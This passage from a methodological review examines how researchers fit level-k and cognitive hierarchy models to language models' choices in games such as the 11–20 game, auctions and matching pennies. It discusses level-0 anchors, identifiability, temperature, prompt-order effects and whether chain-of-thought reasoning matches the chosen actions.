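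To control such beliefs, Chen and colleagues told students that their opponents were rational computers that also expected rationality from others. About 38 percent of the students then had the same order in the ring games and the guessing games, 6 percentage points more than if the two results had been unrelated. When students instead played against other students' earlier choices, the share was no higher than chance would predict. Most students' order therefore changed with the game even when their beliefs were controlled. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that the game itself can distort the order a researcher identifies.

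### What happens when level 0 changes

Kneeland's method avoids the level-0 anchor, but the models that researchers usually fit to language models need one. In the beauty contest, a guess of 22.2 is level 1 if the anchor is 33.3, level 2 if it is 50, and level 3 if it is 75.

Researchers often assume that a level-0 player either makes an obvious choice, such as the largest number, or plays at random. Both assumptions give the same levels from level 1 upwards in the 11–20 game, as Arad and Rubinstein intended, but not in the games that Zhang and Sarkar built. The table shows some of their levels recalculated with a level-0 player who picks every action with equal probability.

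| Game | Action | Level with Zhang and Sarkar's anchor | Level with a random anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 11–20 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Modified 11–20 | 66 | 2 | 3 |
| Ring 11–20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Auction | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Demand game | 10 | none | every level from 1 up |

In the auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins a prize of 12, or each receives 6 if they tie. With an anchor of 0, each level bids one more than the last, so reaching a bid of 10 takes ten steps. With a random anchor, 10 is the best bid for level 1, so reaching it takes one step. In the demand game, 10 is the best reply both to a random opponent and to 10. With a random anchor, every level above 0 therefore chooses 10, and a game that could otherwise distinguish ten levels can distinguish only level 0 from the rest.

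In Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, a level-0 opponent described in words plays the obvious choice, but when they show the model a record of a level-0 opponent's past moves, those moves are random. They therefore advise against comparing results for level-0 opponents across the two conditions.

Random play is also a poor description of people who ignore their opponents. They might pick the action with the highest possible payoff, the one with the best worst case, or the one that could give both players the most. A model with a random level 0 can only treat these habits as reasoning or error. For example, a player who always picks the action with the largest payoff in the table will often choose the same action as a level-1 player, and the estimator will count this as a step of reasoning.

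Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, measured how much the assumed level 0 affects estimates made from people's choices. People played 24 games with random payoffs. For the analysis, the researchers rewrote each payoff as a quantity of some good multiplied by a hidden value, plus a payment, and tested whether different behavioural models could recover that value from the choices. When the value was 5, a cognitive hierarchy model whose level 0 plays at random was off by 193 percent on average. Letting level 0 follow a mixture of simple rules reduced the average error to 6 percent. When the value was 80, the errors were 8 and 5 percent, respectively.

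How level 0 was modeled mattered more than whether the strategic players were modeled with a hierarchy or with quantal response equilibrium. Chui and colleagues wanted to estimate a value rather than a level, but they estimated it together with τ, so a poor model of level 0 could distort either estimate. Strategic reasoning still contributed something, since the rules alone missed the value by 11 to 14 percent.

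### One frequency, two parameters

Even with the right anchor, a game may provide too little data to estimate all the parameters. Jia and colleagues estimate both τ and γ, the rate at which precision rises with level, for each game. In a symmetric game with two actions, 30 answers provide only one number for estimating both, the share of answers in which the model chose the first action.

Suppose one action always pays 1 point more than the other, and a language model chooses it in 24 of 30 runs. The likelihood is highest when the predicted probability of that action is 0.8. A level-k player chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−γk)), and averaging over the Poisson distribution of levels gives

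p(τ, γ) = Σ_k [e^(−τ) τ^k / k!] × 1/(1 + exp(−γk)).

This equals 0.8 when τ is about 3.2 and γ is 0.5, when τ is about 1.8 and γ is 1, and when τ is 0.92 and γ is so large that nobody above level 0 makes mistakes. All these pairs fit the data equally well. A fitting program will still return one of them, depending on where its search starts and stops.

The method of Liu and colleagues has the same problem with more parameters, because the likelihood, as printed, is used to fit the level weights and error rates to one game at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects. A language model that defects 80 percent of the time could therefore be entirely at level 1 or entirely at level 3, with an error rate of 0.2 in either case, or it could be 40 percent level 0 and 60 percent level 1 with no errors. These three fits have mean levels of 1, 3 and 0.6 but the same likelihood,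 so restarting the search from different points cannot show which is correct.

Liu and colleagues also report that the predicted choices at levels 3 and 4 were nearly identical for all six models, and take this as support for a cap on levels. But the formula derives those predictions largely from the payoffs. In a game where the best responses stop changing after level 3, the two predictions will match no matter how deeply the player reasons.

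### Why 4.225 keeps appearing

In the basic results of Jia and colleagues, a τ of 4.225 or 4.226 appears 14 times, across seven models. This repetition more likely comes from the formula than from an upper limit set by the researchers. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions a limit, and o1-preview has a τ of 4.741 in another game.

Other values in their table offer a clue. If γ is so large that every player above level 0 chooses the better action, the predicted share is

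p = 1 − e^(−τ)/2, so τ = −ln(2(1 − p)).

A share of 18 out of 30 gives a τ of 0.223, 24 gives 0.916, 26 gives 1.322 and 27 gives 1.609. All four values appear in the table for two-action games. The search probably set γ very high in these cases, which made τ the choice frequency on a different scale.

For 30 out of 30, the formula has no finite answer, since a higher τ always fits better. However, the model that Jia and colleagues print stops at some maximum level, and they do not rescale the Poisson weights to add up to 1. If the maximum is 10, the predicted share becomes

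p = e^(−τ) × (Σ τ^k/k! − 1/2), with k running from 0 to 10.

Raising τ now reduces the share of random players at level 0, but it also moves players above level 10, where the formula drops them. The two effects balance when τ^10/10! = 1/2, which gives τ = (10!/2)^(1/10) = 4.225. A maximum level of 20 would have given 8.02. Jia and colleagues do not state their maximum, so the figure of 10 is a reconstruction, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It does not explain some other repeated values, such as 3.550 and 3.944.

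If the reconstruction is right, 4.225 means only that a model chose the better action all 30 times. Twelve of the 14 cases come from two games in which the player does not know which of two payoff tables applies. The same action pays more in both tables whatever the opponent does, so a model can choose it without thinking about the opponent or which table applies. The other two cases come from a stag hunt with a high reward for cooperation, where cooperating is the best reply to random play and therefore to every level above it.

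### Better games and better checks

Fitting several games together can help, because parameter values that predict the same choices in one game may predict different choices in another. In the example with 24 choices out of 30, suppose a second game doubles the advantage of the better action to 2 points. The pair with a τ of 0.92 still predicts that the model will choose the better action 80 percent of the time, while the pairs with a τ of 1.8 and 3.2 predict 88 and about 90 percent. The second game can separate the first pair from the other two, but distinguishing 88 from 90 percent would take hundreds of answers, since the standard error with 30 is about 6 percentage points.

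This works only if γ is the same in both games, and Jia and colleagues let γ differ from game to game. Ten two-action games with one shared τ and ten separate γs would provide only ten frequencies, too few to estimate eleven parameters. Estimating them would require games with more actions, or a rule that links γ to some measurable feature of the game.

Predicting choices in new games is a harder test of a model than fitting choices in old ones. In *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018) fitted four models to people's choices in the 11–20 game, then used them to predict choices in five similar games. The models that predicted best assume it is common knowledge among players that everyone makes errors. The standard level-k model describes choices in the original game well but lacks this assumption.

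A likelihood profile shows how precisely the data determine one parameter. The researcher fixes τ at one value, finds the γ that fits best, records the likelihood, and repeats this for other values of τ. With 24 choices out of 30, the profile rises until τ reaches 0.92 and then stays flat. The usual 95 percent range starts at 0.32 and has no upper end. Reporting a τ of 0.92 without that range would hide that a τ of 5 fits the data equally well.

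Changing the game sometimes solves this problem. If every payoff in Chui and colleagues' study had been only the hidden value times a quantity, the researchers could not have separated that value from the precision λ, which has no scale of its own. They fixed the scale by adding known payments. When they set those payments to zero, their estimates were wrong by up to a factor of about ten.

Researchers can also test an estimator on simulated players whose parameters they know. They might generate 30 choices with a τ of 2 and a γ of 1, fit the model, and repeat this many times to see whether the estimates of τ centre on 2. Chui and colleagues ran such checks and found a fault in one of their models, whose level-0 players followed simple rules without error. The search often stopped at parameters that fitted the simulated choices worse than the true ones did. This fault would have been much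 harder to notice with real choices, because nobody knows their true parameters.

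## Does the stated reasoning agree with the level fitted to choices?

One action can fit several levels, but a language model usually writes something before it acts, and it may state what it expects its opponent to do. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-0 player asks for 70, and each higher level asks for 2 less. Suppose a model writes that its opponent will ask for 62, the level-4 request. A player who replies to level 4 is at level 5, so the model's stated depth is 5. Its acted depth is the level of its own request, so the two depths agree if it asks for 60, the level-5 request.

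A request can agree with the model's stated reasoning and still be wrong. If the opponent is at level 5 and requests 60, the correct request is 58. A model that predicts 62 and requests 60 is therefore wrong, even though 60 is the best reply to its stated prediction. A model that predicts 62 but requests 58 would be correct by luck, since its request is inconsistent with its stated prediction.

Comparing a model's stated depth with its fitted level also requires a common scale. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, had models play a two-player beauty contest and report how many nested beliefs their reasoning contained. GPT-4o's mean guess implied level 3.69, but it reported 2.27 beliefs on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku's guess implied level 1.28, and it reported 2.17. These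 gaps may not mean that text and choice conflict, because the belief count includes the player's own perspective, while the level counts steps down from a guess of 50. Even a perfectly consistent model could therefore get two different numbers.

### When the prompt describes the opponent

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar put the depth of a model's stated reasoning and the depth of its choices on one scale. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro on the four games they built to separate levels. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct replies ranged from level 1 to level 10. Each model played each case 20 times.

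In one condition, the prompt described the opponent. For levels 0 to 3, it explained how the opponent thinks. For level 4 and above, it named the level and stated the level-k rule.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as the judge. It received the rules and the player's chain of thought, and copied out the expected action stated there, with a supporting quotation. It did not receive the description of the opponent or the submitted action, though a chain of thought often includes the submitted action.

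Stated depth nearly matched acted depth for all four models at almost every level. Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek chose the correct action in 71 to 93 percent of runs, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in only 41 to 54 percent of runs, but was within one level of it in 91 to 100 percent.

Sonnet's text helps explain the shortfall. The judge also copied out the sequence of actions that each model wrote while working up through the levels. Sonnet's steps were mostly correct best responses, but beyond level 4 it took one step too few. For example, a level-5 opponent asks for 60, but a model that makes this mistake expects 62 and so asks for 60 itself. The request alone would show only that the model was one level short, while the text shows that it responded correctly to a wrong prediction of the opponent's request.

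Level 4 may not be the limit of Sonnet's reasoning. Its errors begin at about the point where the prompt switches from describing the opponent to naming its level, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth. They also requested a reasoning mode only for Gemma and Qwen and left the other two models at the provider's default, so the models may not have had equal opportunity to reason.

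The close agreement is also somewhat overstated. Zhang and Sarkar compare the depths only in runs where the stated expectation and the action each match exactly one level. This excludes confused chains of thought more often than clear ones, so they call the agreement an upper estimate. The result also depends on a single judge from the same family as one of the players. The study's software checks that the judge's quotations appear in the text, but not that the judge picked the right sentence as the player's final expectation.

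### When the model sees only past moves

In the other condition, the prompt didn't describe the opponent, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions. Zhang and Sarkar generated these actions with a quantal response formula, at a precision of 1, 3 or 10. At precisions of 1 and 3, accuracy fell and the stated and acted depths no longer matched. At a precision of 10, they matched except when the correct level was 1 or 10.

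The table gives the percentage of correct actions at a precision of 10. The last row gives this percentage for a player who knows the opponent's true choice probabilities and makes the best reply to them. That row is calculated from the payoffs and the formula for the histories.

| Player | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Auction, within one level | Demand game | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
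| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 | 14.0 | 86.0 | 2.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 90.5 | 10.0 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.0 | 14.0 | 77.5 | 2.5 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 80.5 | 18.0 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 55.0 |
| Best reply to true probabilities | 80 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 44 |

Even a perfect player would score only 10 percent in the auction and zero in the demand game, because the scoring assumes the opponent always makes its most likely choice, while the opponent in the histories often chooses something else. This weakens Zhang and Sarkar's conclusion that having to infer the opponent's level from past play sharply reduces accuracy.

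In the auction, for example, a level-4 opponent bids 4 in 63 percent of cases, 5 in 23 percent and 6 in 9 percent. A bid of 5 is scored as correct and earns 4.0 points on average, but a bid of 6 earns 4.9 because it also beats the opponent's bids of 5. Against every opponent from level 1 to level 8, the best reply is one level above the one scored as correct, and the models tended to choose that higher reply when they missed.

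The gap is larger in the demand game. A level-1 opponent demands 19 only 41 percent of the time and otherwise demands less. Demanding 18, the "correct" reply, earns 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns 10.5.

The low scores in these two games are therefore poor evidence of shallow reasoning, but they also don't prove that the models worked out the best replies. In the ring game, taking 20 often earns more points than following the levels, and the models scored above the perfect player, which suggests that they sometimes followed the levels even when doing so earned them fewer points.

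The widest gap between the depth of reasoning the models stated and the depth they acted on has a similar explanation. In the modified 11–20 game, the correct reply to a level-9 opponent is 50, the level-10 request. In 64 of 80 runs, the models requested 70, the level-0 choice, although their stated expectations of the opponent were nearly right. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 default.

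However, the level-9 opponent asks for 52 only 76 percent of the time. Asking for 50 earns the bonus of 24 only in those cases, so it averages 50 + 24 × 0.76, or about 68.3. Asking for 70 always earns 70, and asking for 68 averages slightly more, at 70.2. A model could correctly write that its opponent will probably ask for 52 and then sensibly ask for 70. Its stated depth would be 10 and its acted depth 0, but the two would not contradict each other.

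A stated depth treats the model's expectation as certain, so it cannot distinguish this case from a real contradiction. A better check is whether the action is the best reply to the full range of choices the model described as possible, weighted by their stated likelihoods. Zhang and Sarkar define such a check but do not report how often the models passed it.

When the models faced a level-0 opponent with a random history, they often acted well above level 1. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as taking too many steps of reasoning. But in the auction, a player who reasons just one step from random bids will bid 10, which the scoring counts as level 10.

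### Writing about what the opponent thinks

The judge also recorded whether the chain of thought described the opponent as reasoning about the model's choice, which Zhang and Sarkar call explicit mentalizing. The figures below are for the condition with past moves. The overall accuracy combines the other three columns.

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy without mentalizing (%) | Accuracy with mentalizing (%) | Runs with mentalizing (%) |
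|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 17.6 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 15.7 | 20.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.3 | 12.4 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.6 | 19.3 | 40.3 | 6.0 |

Every model was more accurate in runs where it mentalized. Zhang and Sarkar's figures do not support their further claim that models that mentalize more perform better, because Sonnet mentalized least and had the highest overall accuracy.

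The difference within each model may come from the games. Accuracy was above 80 percent in one game and below 3 percent in another, so a model that mentalized more in the easier game would appear to benefit from it. The label is also less reliable than the stated depth, because the judge has to interpret the text as well as copy a number from it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and had a judge label how the models recovered. The share of recoveries labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the wording of the judge's prompt.

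### Messages and beliefs from people

Economists have the same problem with people, and in 2014 Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski devised a way to record a player's reasoning before the final choice. Players form teams of two and share the earnings. Each player sends their partner a suggested choice and a message arguing for it, before seeing the partner's suggestion and message. Both then make a final decision, and a computer picks one of the two to count for the team. The message is a player's only way to influence their partner, so players have a reason to explain their thinking.

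In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 72 students. Research assistants first read the messages without the suggested choices. They noted the lowest level that fitted each message and what the writer assumed about players who do not think strategically. They then saw the suggested choice and noted the highest level that fitted both the message and the choice. They could leave an entry blank if a message gave too little information.

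In the beauty contest, 35 of the 72 students revealed their starting point, which averaged 57.6 instead of the usual 50. One step from 57.6 gives a guess of 38.4, just outside Nagel's range for level 1.

The messages matter more in a version of the 11–20 game where the numbers are in a row of boxes, running from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A player gets the bonus by picking the box just to the left of the opponent's. If the reasoning starts from 20, level 1 picks 11, level 2 picks 12, and level 9 picks 19. Many people pick 19, which looks like nine steps of reasoning. The assistants classed 31 students as level 0 based on their messages, and eight of those students had suggested 19.

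Zhang and Sarkar would have had to leave players who state no expectation out of their comparison, because those players have no stated depth. Recording a lowest and a highest level for each chain of thought would keep them in and show how often the text fits more than one level.

Another method is to ask people for their beliefs. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, David Gill and Yaroslav Rosokha used data from 394 students who chose one of ten strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The students also estimated how many of the others would choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. Two students might both choose to defect in every round but hold different beliefs. A student who thinks all ten strategies are equally likely fits level 1, and one who expects everyone else to defect fits level 2. A third student who always defected fit neither level,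 because they expected half of the others to defect constantly and half to use a strategy that punishes each defection twice.

Gill and Rosokha classify a student as level 1 or 2 if the student's beliefs and strategy are both close enough to what that level predicts. They measure closeness by the share of possible earnings that the student gives up, and set the limit that places the most students at a single level. In the first game, 15 percent fitted only level 1, 20 percent only level 2, 35 percent both and 31 percent neither. Only about a third could therefore be given a single level, even though each student had given both a strategy and a full set of beliefs. About half of the students chose a strategy that earned at least 95 percent of what the best reply to their own beliefs would have earned.

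The order of the questions matters too. In the first game, the students chose a strategy before they learned that they would have to report their beliefs. The question could not affect the choice, but a student could have adjusted the reported belief to justify the choice. In a chain of thought, the belief comes before the choice and can influence it.

### What agreement can prove

If a model writes that the others will guess 33 and then guesses 22, its stated and acted depths are both 2. The written expectation may have led to the guess, or the model may have recalled 22 as a good answer to a familiar game and written reasoning that ends there. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the second possibility more generally, noting that a chain of thought can correlate strongly with an answer that the model takes directly from the prompt. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers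 have to change the chain and see whether the answer changes.

There is good evidence that models' stated reasoning leaves out things that influenced them. Jia and Mu cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. If a game's wording makes one number seem natural, a model could likewise choose that number and give only strategic reasons.

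Jia and Mu tested whether a model's written steps affect its answers. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent. The kind of error does not explain the difference between tasks, since changing a number or an operation caused wrong answers 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in school mathematics.

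The written steps therefore mattered most when the model found the task hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other recent work. Reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer, but a model could also keep writing long after its answer was settled. In a game, a model may not need text to work out that 68 is the best reply to 70, but reaching level 9 without writing anything down is much harder. Agreement between the stated reasoning and the fitted level is therefore better evidence that the text mattered at level 9 than at level 1. However, Jia and Mu used small models and no games, and a model trained to reason at length was less likely to carry the error through to its answer.

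They also distinguish text that constrains the answer from text that describes the computation behind it. A model might answer with the number written in its reasoning even if the explanation around that number bears little resemblance to its internal processing.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* provides more direct evidence from a game. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five types of scripted opponent. They tracked the model's view of its opponent and its intended move through each chain of thought. The view settled between 29 and 88 percent of the way through, depending on the type of opponent, while the move typically settled only at 98 percent. Changes in the view also predicted later changes in the move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the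 view.

We would expect this order if beliefs guide choices, and it counts against the idea that the model always chose first and explained afterwards. But the model did not always need a correct belief to choose well. Against an opponent who moved at random, it identified the opponent's type in only 26 percent of rounds, yet it gave the best action a probability of 87 percent, because it tended to defect when unsure. A judge comparing a wrong belief with a good action would find no agreement, although the model's uncertainty may have produced the action.

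The written chain also left things out. The researchers used a technique that shows which words a model's internal activity is pushing it towards. In one round, it detected "exploit" 605 tokens before the model first wrote the word, and in many rounds it detected other concepts that never reached the text. The final belief in a chain can also differ from earlier ones. In 94.6 percent of the cases where the model misidentified an opponent who copied its previous move, it had identified that opponent correctly earlier in the same chain. A stated depth based on the last expectation in the text would miss this reversal.

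In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu ran a stronger test by changing the models' internal activity without changing the prompt. In repeated two-action games, they shifted this activity in three models towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy. The models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation. In about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, their choices moved towards those they made against an opponent who really played that strategy.

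The belief therefore had only a weak effect. In about 95 percent of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief that researchers decoded from its activity than it did with its own choice. The beliefs that models stated when asked showed the same pattern. This was partly because the models favoured the action labelled A. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between stated belief and action largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

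Zhang and Sarkar found near-perfect agreement, which seems to conflict with these results, but their models wrote out their reasoning before acting. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote a model's decoded belief into its prompt, its choices changed more than when the belief was only internal, although its payoffs did not reliably improve. So writing down an expectation may help create the agreement. If so, the stated depth would describe how the model plays when it reasons in writing, but might not describe how it plays when it answers immediately.

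Researchers could test whether the stated reasoning drives the choice by editing the expectation in a chain of thought. Suppose a model in the modified 11–20 game has written that its opponent will ask for 60. The researcher changes 60 to 64, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model then asks for 62, the written expectation controls the request. If it still asks for 58 without correcting the number, something other than the written expectation produced the request, even though the original text and action agreed.

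## Is variation across samples and prompts variation in level?

If 100 people play the beauty contest and their guesses cluster near 33 and near 22, economists conclude that some of them are at level 1 and others at level 2. If 100 answers from one language model form the same two clusters, different players cannot be the cause. The model's chains of thought might stop at different steps, which would resemble a mixture of levels. But the temperature or the wording of the prompt might also produce the clusters without affecting how far the model reasons.

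### How temperature changes a fitted level

Suppose a model answers with a single token, and its score for each action is λ times the action's expected payoff, u. Sampling at temperature T divides every score by T, so

P(a) ∝ exp(λu_a / T) = exp((λ/T) · u_a).

A researcher who fits quantal response to the answers will therefore estimate a precision of λ/T. Doubling the temperature halves the fitted precision without changing the model's scores or the computation behind them.

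Temperature can change a fitted level in the same way. The table shows a choice between two actions whose payoffs differ by 1 point. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses the better action four times as often as the other. The last column gives τ in a simple cognitive hierarchy, in which level 0 chooses either action with equal probability and every higher level takes the better one.

| Temperature | Better action chosen (%) | Fitted λ | Fitted τ |
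|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94 | 2.77 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 80 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Temperature also changes the shares in a fitted mixture of levels. In the earlier example of a model that answers the beauty contest with 33, 22 or 0 in a single token, the estimated share of equilibrium players in a level-k fit would be 2 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 10 percent at 1 and 19 percent at 2.

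None of these calculations works for a model that reasons before it answers, because most of the randomness is in the chain of thought. Suppose 70 percent of chains start with the prediction that the others will guess 50 and end at 33, while the rest start with the prediction that they will guess 33 and end at 22. If the two openings differ in a single token, doubling the temperature changes the split to about 60 and 40. The share of level-2 players in a level-k fit would increase, so the fitted level would rise with temperature instead of falling. The size of the change depends on how likely the model was to write each opening, which may be unrelated to the payoffs of 33 and 22. In a real chain, hundreds of tokens vary in this way, and later steps can correct earlier ones, so no simple formula links temperature to λ.

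### An even split can hide a fixed rule

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models on asymmetric matching pennies, a game in which one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. With a base prize of $100, Column earns $200 for Top–Right or Bottom–Left and $100 otherwise. Row earns $200 for Bottom–Right, k times $100 for Top–Left, and $100 otherwise, where k is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, because only an even split leaves Column indifferent between Left and Right. Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

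Foster does not fit levels, but they are easy to work out for k = 4. Against a random Column, Top earns Row $250 on average and Bottom earns $150, so a level-1 Row plays Top. A level-1 Column is indifferent. If it chooses by coin toss, a level-2 Row also plays Top. A level-2 Column expects Row to play Top, so it plays Right, and a level-3 Row therefore plays Bottom.

The three models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, played both with immediate one-letter answers and with reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash always reasoned. The prompts labelled the actions with neutral letters, and Foster wrote 12 variants of each prompt by combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. For each role and set of payoffs, the downloadable models answered every variant 40 times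 and the others 10 times, always in a fresh conversation.

The table shows how often a model chose Top as Row, or Left as Column, with a base prize of $100.

| Model | Answer | Role | k | When listed first (%) | When listed second (%) | Pooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Immediate | Row | 4 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 | Immediate | Row | 8 | 100 | 85 | 92 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Immediate | Row | 4 | 53 | 55 | 54 |
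| Nemotron 3.5 | Reasoned | Column | 4 | 92 | 3 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8 | Reasoned | Row | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Reasoned | Row | 4 | 73 | 50 | 62 |

In the first row, Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 480 replies. An estimator given only the pooled share of 50 percent could put the model at level 0, playing at random, or split it evenly between levels 1 and 3. A researcher using only one listing order would have found a perfectly consistent player, at level 1 or 2 if Top was listed first and at level 3 or higher if Top was listed second.

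Action labels can also affect choices. Nemotron's immediate answers hardly depended on listing order, but across the whole game it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. In 35 of 36 cases for the immediate answers at k = 4 and k = 8, Foster could reject the hypothesis that all 12 variants shared one choice probability.

Presenting the options in both orders keeps a researcher from mistaking an order effect for a preference, but pooling the answers can still distort the fitted precision. Suppose the payoffs add 1 to the log-odds of choosing Top, while listing Top first adds 3 and listing it second subtracts 3. The language model then chooses Top 98 percent of the time in one order and 12 percent in the other. The pooled share is 55 percent, which implies log-odds of 0.2, a fifth of the payoffs' true effect. A statistical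 model with a separate term for listing order would recover the right value.

Reasoning removed most of this sensitivity when the payoffs clearly favoured one action. At k = 8, all six models chose Top as Row in at least 95 percent of replies with reasoning. In a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 percent of people did the same. At k = 2, where Top and Bottom earn the same against a random opponent, all six models almost always chose the first action listed. So prompt variants matter most in games where a model has little reason to prefer one action, and level-0 play is especially easy to misdiagnose in those games.

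### Could the spread be deliberate?

In equilibrium, players randomise in both matching pennies and the 11–20 game, so a model that had worked out the equilibrium might vary its answers on purpose. To check whether models can do this, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability between 1 and 99 percent.

They could not. When the two probabilities differed, four of the models chose the more likely letter every time after reasoning, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 954 of 960 replies. Foster also read 16 of Gemma 4's reasoned replies and 12 of Qwen3.8's from the game itself. In all 28, the model computed the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma 4 compared equilibrium play to flipping a coin, then reasoned that it had to pick one action and chose Top. A model can solve a game and still give an answer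 that a level-k fit assigns to level 1.

With a tool that returned random numbers, all six models came within 3 percentage points of the stated probabilities on average, versus errors of 15 to 19 points without it. In the game, the effect depended on whether a model used the tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision, and at k = 4 its share of Top fell from 99 percent to 50 percent, the equilibrium share. A fit to its choices as Row would show this as a fall to level 0. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 percent of decisions at k = 2 but only 7 percent at k = 4 and k = 8, where it still chose Top almost every time.

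Foster also estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning a model's habits from half of its replies and playing against the other half. Without the tool, the opponent earned 16 to 56 percent more than in equilibrium, depending on the model. With it, the gain was 4 to 14 percent for four models and indistinguishable from zero for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

### Runs that seem to reason to different depths

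Gemini 3.8 Flash is the best candidate for a real mixture of levels. As Row at k = 4, it chose Top in 64 percent of replies across all base prizes, and its answers to the same prompt often differed. Foster read ten of its replies as Row at k = 4 and k = 8. In eight, it chose Top, reasoning that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, which fits level 1 or 2. In the other two, it chose Bottom, using the level-3 argument that Column would expect Row to go for the large prize and would therefore play Right.

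The model's estimate of the probability of Left might also vary only slightly between replies. Top is the better choice when this probability is above 25 percent at k = 4, or above 12.5 percent at k = 8. With an estimate of 20 percent, the model should choose Bottom at k = 4 and Top at k = 8, which would look like a drop in level although the estimate is the same. This could explain why Gemini's share of Top rose to 99 percent at k = 8.

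Listing order and memory could also have contributed. With a $100 prize and k = 4, Gemini chose Top in 44 of 60 replies when Top was listed first and in 30 of 60 when it was listed second. Gemini named Goeree or Holt in its reasoning in 42 percent of these replies, so it had recognised the game.

A wide spread of requests in the 11–20 game need not reflect strategic reasoning. For *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 answers between February and April 2024 from each of eight models, all long superseded: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Claude 3 and four Llama models. Most of the models asked for 20 or 19, which count as levels 0 and 1. GPT-3.5's requests covered every level and varied more than those of Arad and Rubinstein's students.

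An estimator would count a request for 12 as level 8, whatever the reason for it. If GPT-3.5's answers were treated as a mixture of levels, they would therefore include some of the deepest reasoning ever recorded in this game. But when Gao and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, GPT-3.5 often justified 12, 15 or 16 as the highest request that guaranteed a profit, although the highest such request is 20. Both Claude models sometimes explained their choices as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more, and Claude 3 Opus also cited fairness to the other player as a reason for choosing high numbers.

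Changing the prompt without changing the payoffs also changed the answers. Asking in Chinese instead of English made GPT-4's requests shallower and concentrated GPT-3.5's at intermediate levels. Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a rational or a human player narrowed its requests to levels that people rarely choose. Giving the models demographic personas did not make their answers more varied.

Worked examples had the clearest effect. Gao and colleagues showed the models three sample answers with reasons, either 18, 19 and 20 or 11, 12 and 13, and the models' requests generally clustered around the sample numbers. A model can therefore move from level 1 to level 8 just by copying an example.

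Kader and Lee put worked examples in their beauty contest prompts to help the models understand the rules, but the examples may also have influenced the models' guesses. In the standard version, one example describes a player who wins by choosing 14, close to the level-3 guess of 14.8. Repeating the game with different numbers in the examples would show whether they affected the guesses.

### One level per model?

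Teo argues that a single model has one level rather than a mixture of levels. On this account, a higher temperature only widens the spread of answers around that level. If Teo is right, most of the spread in repeated answers is noise.

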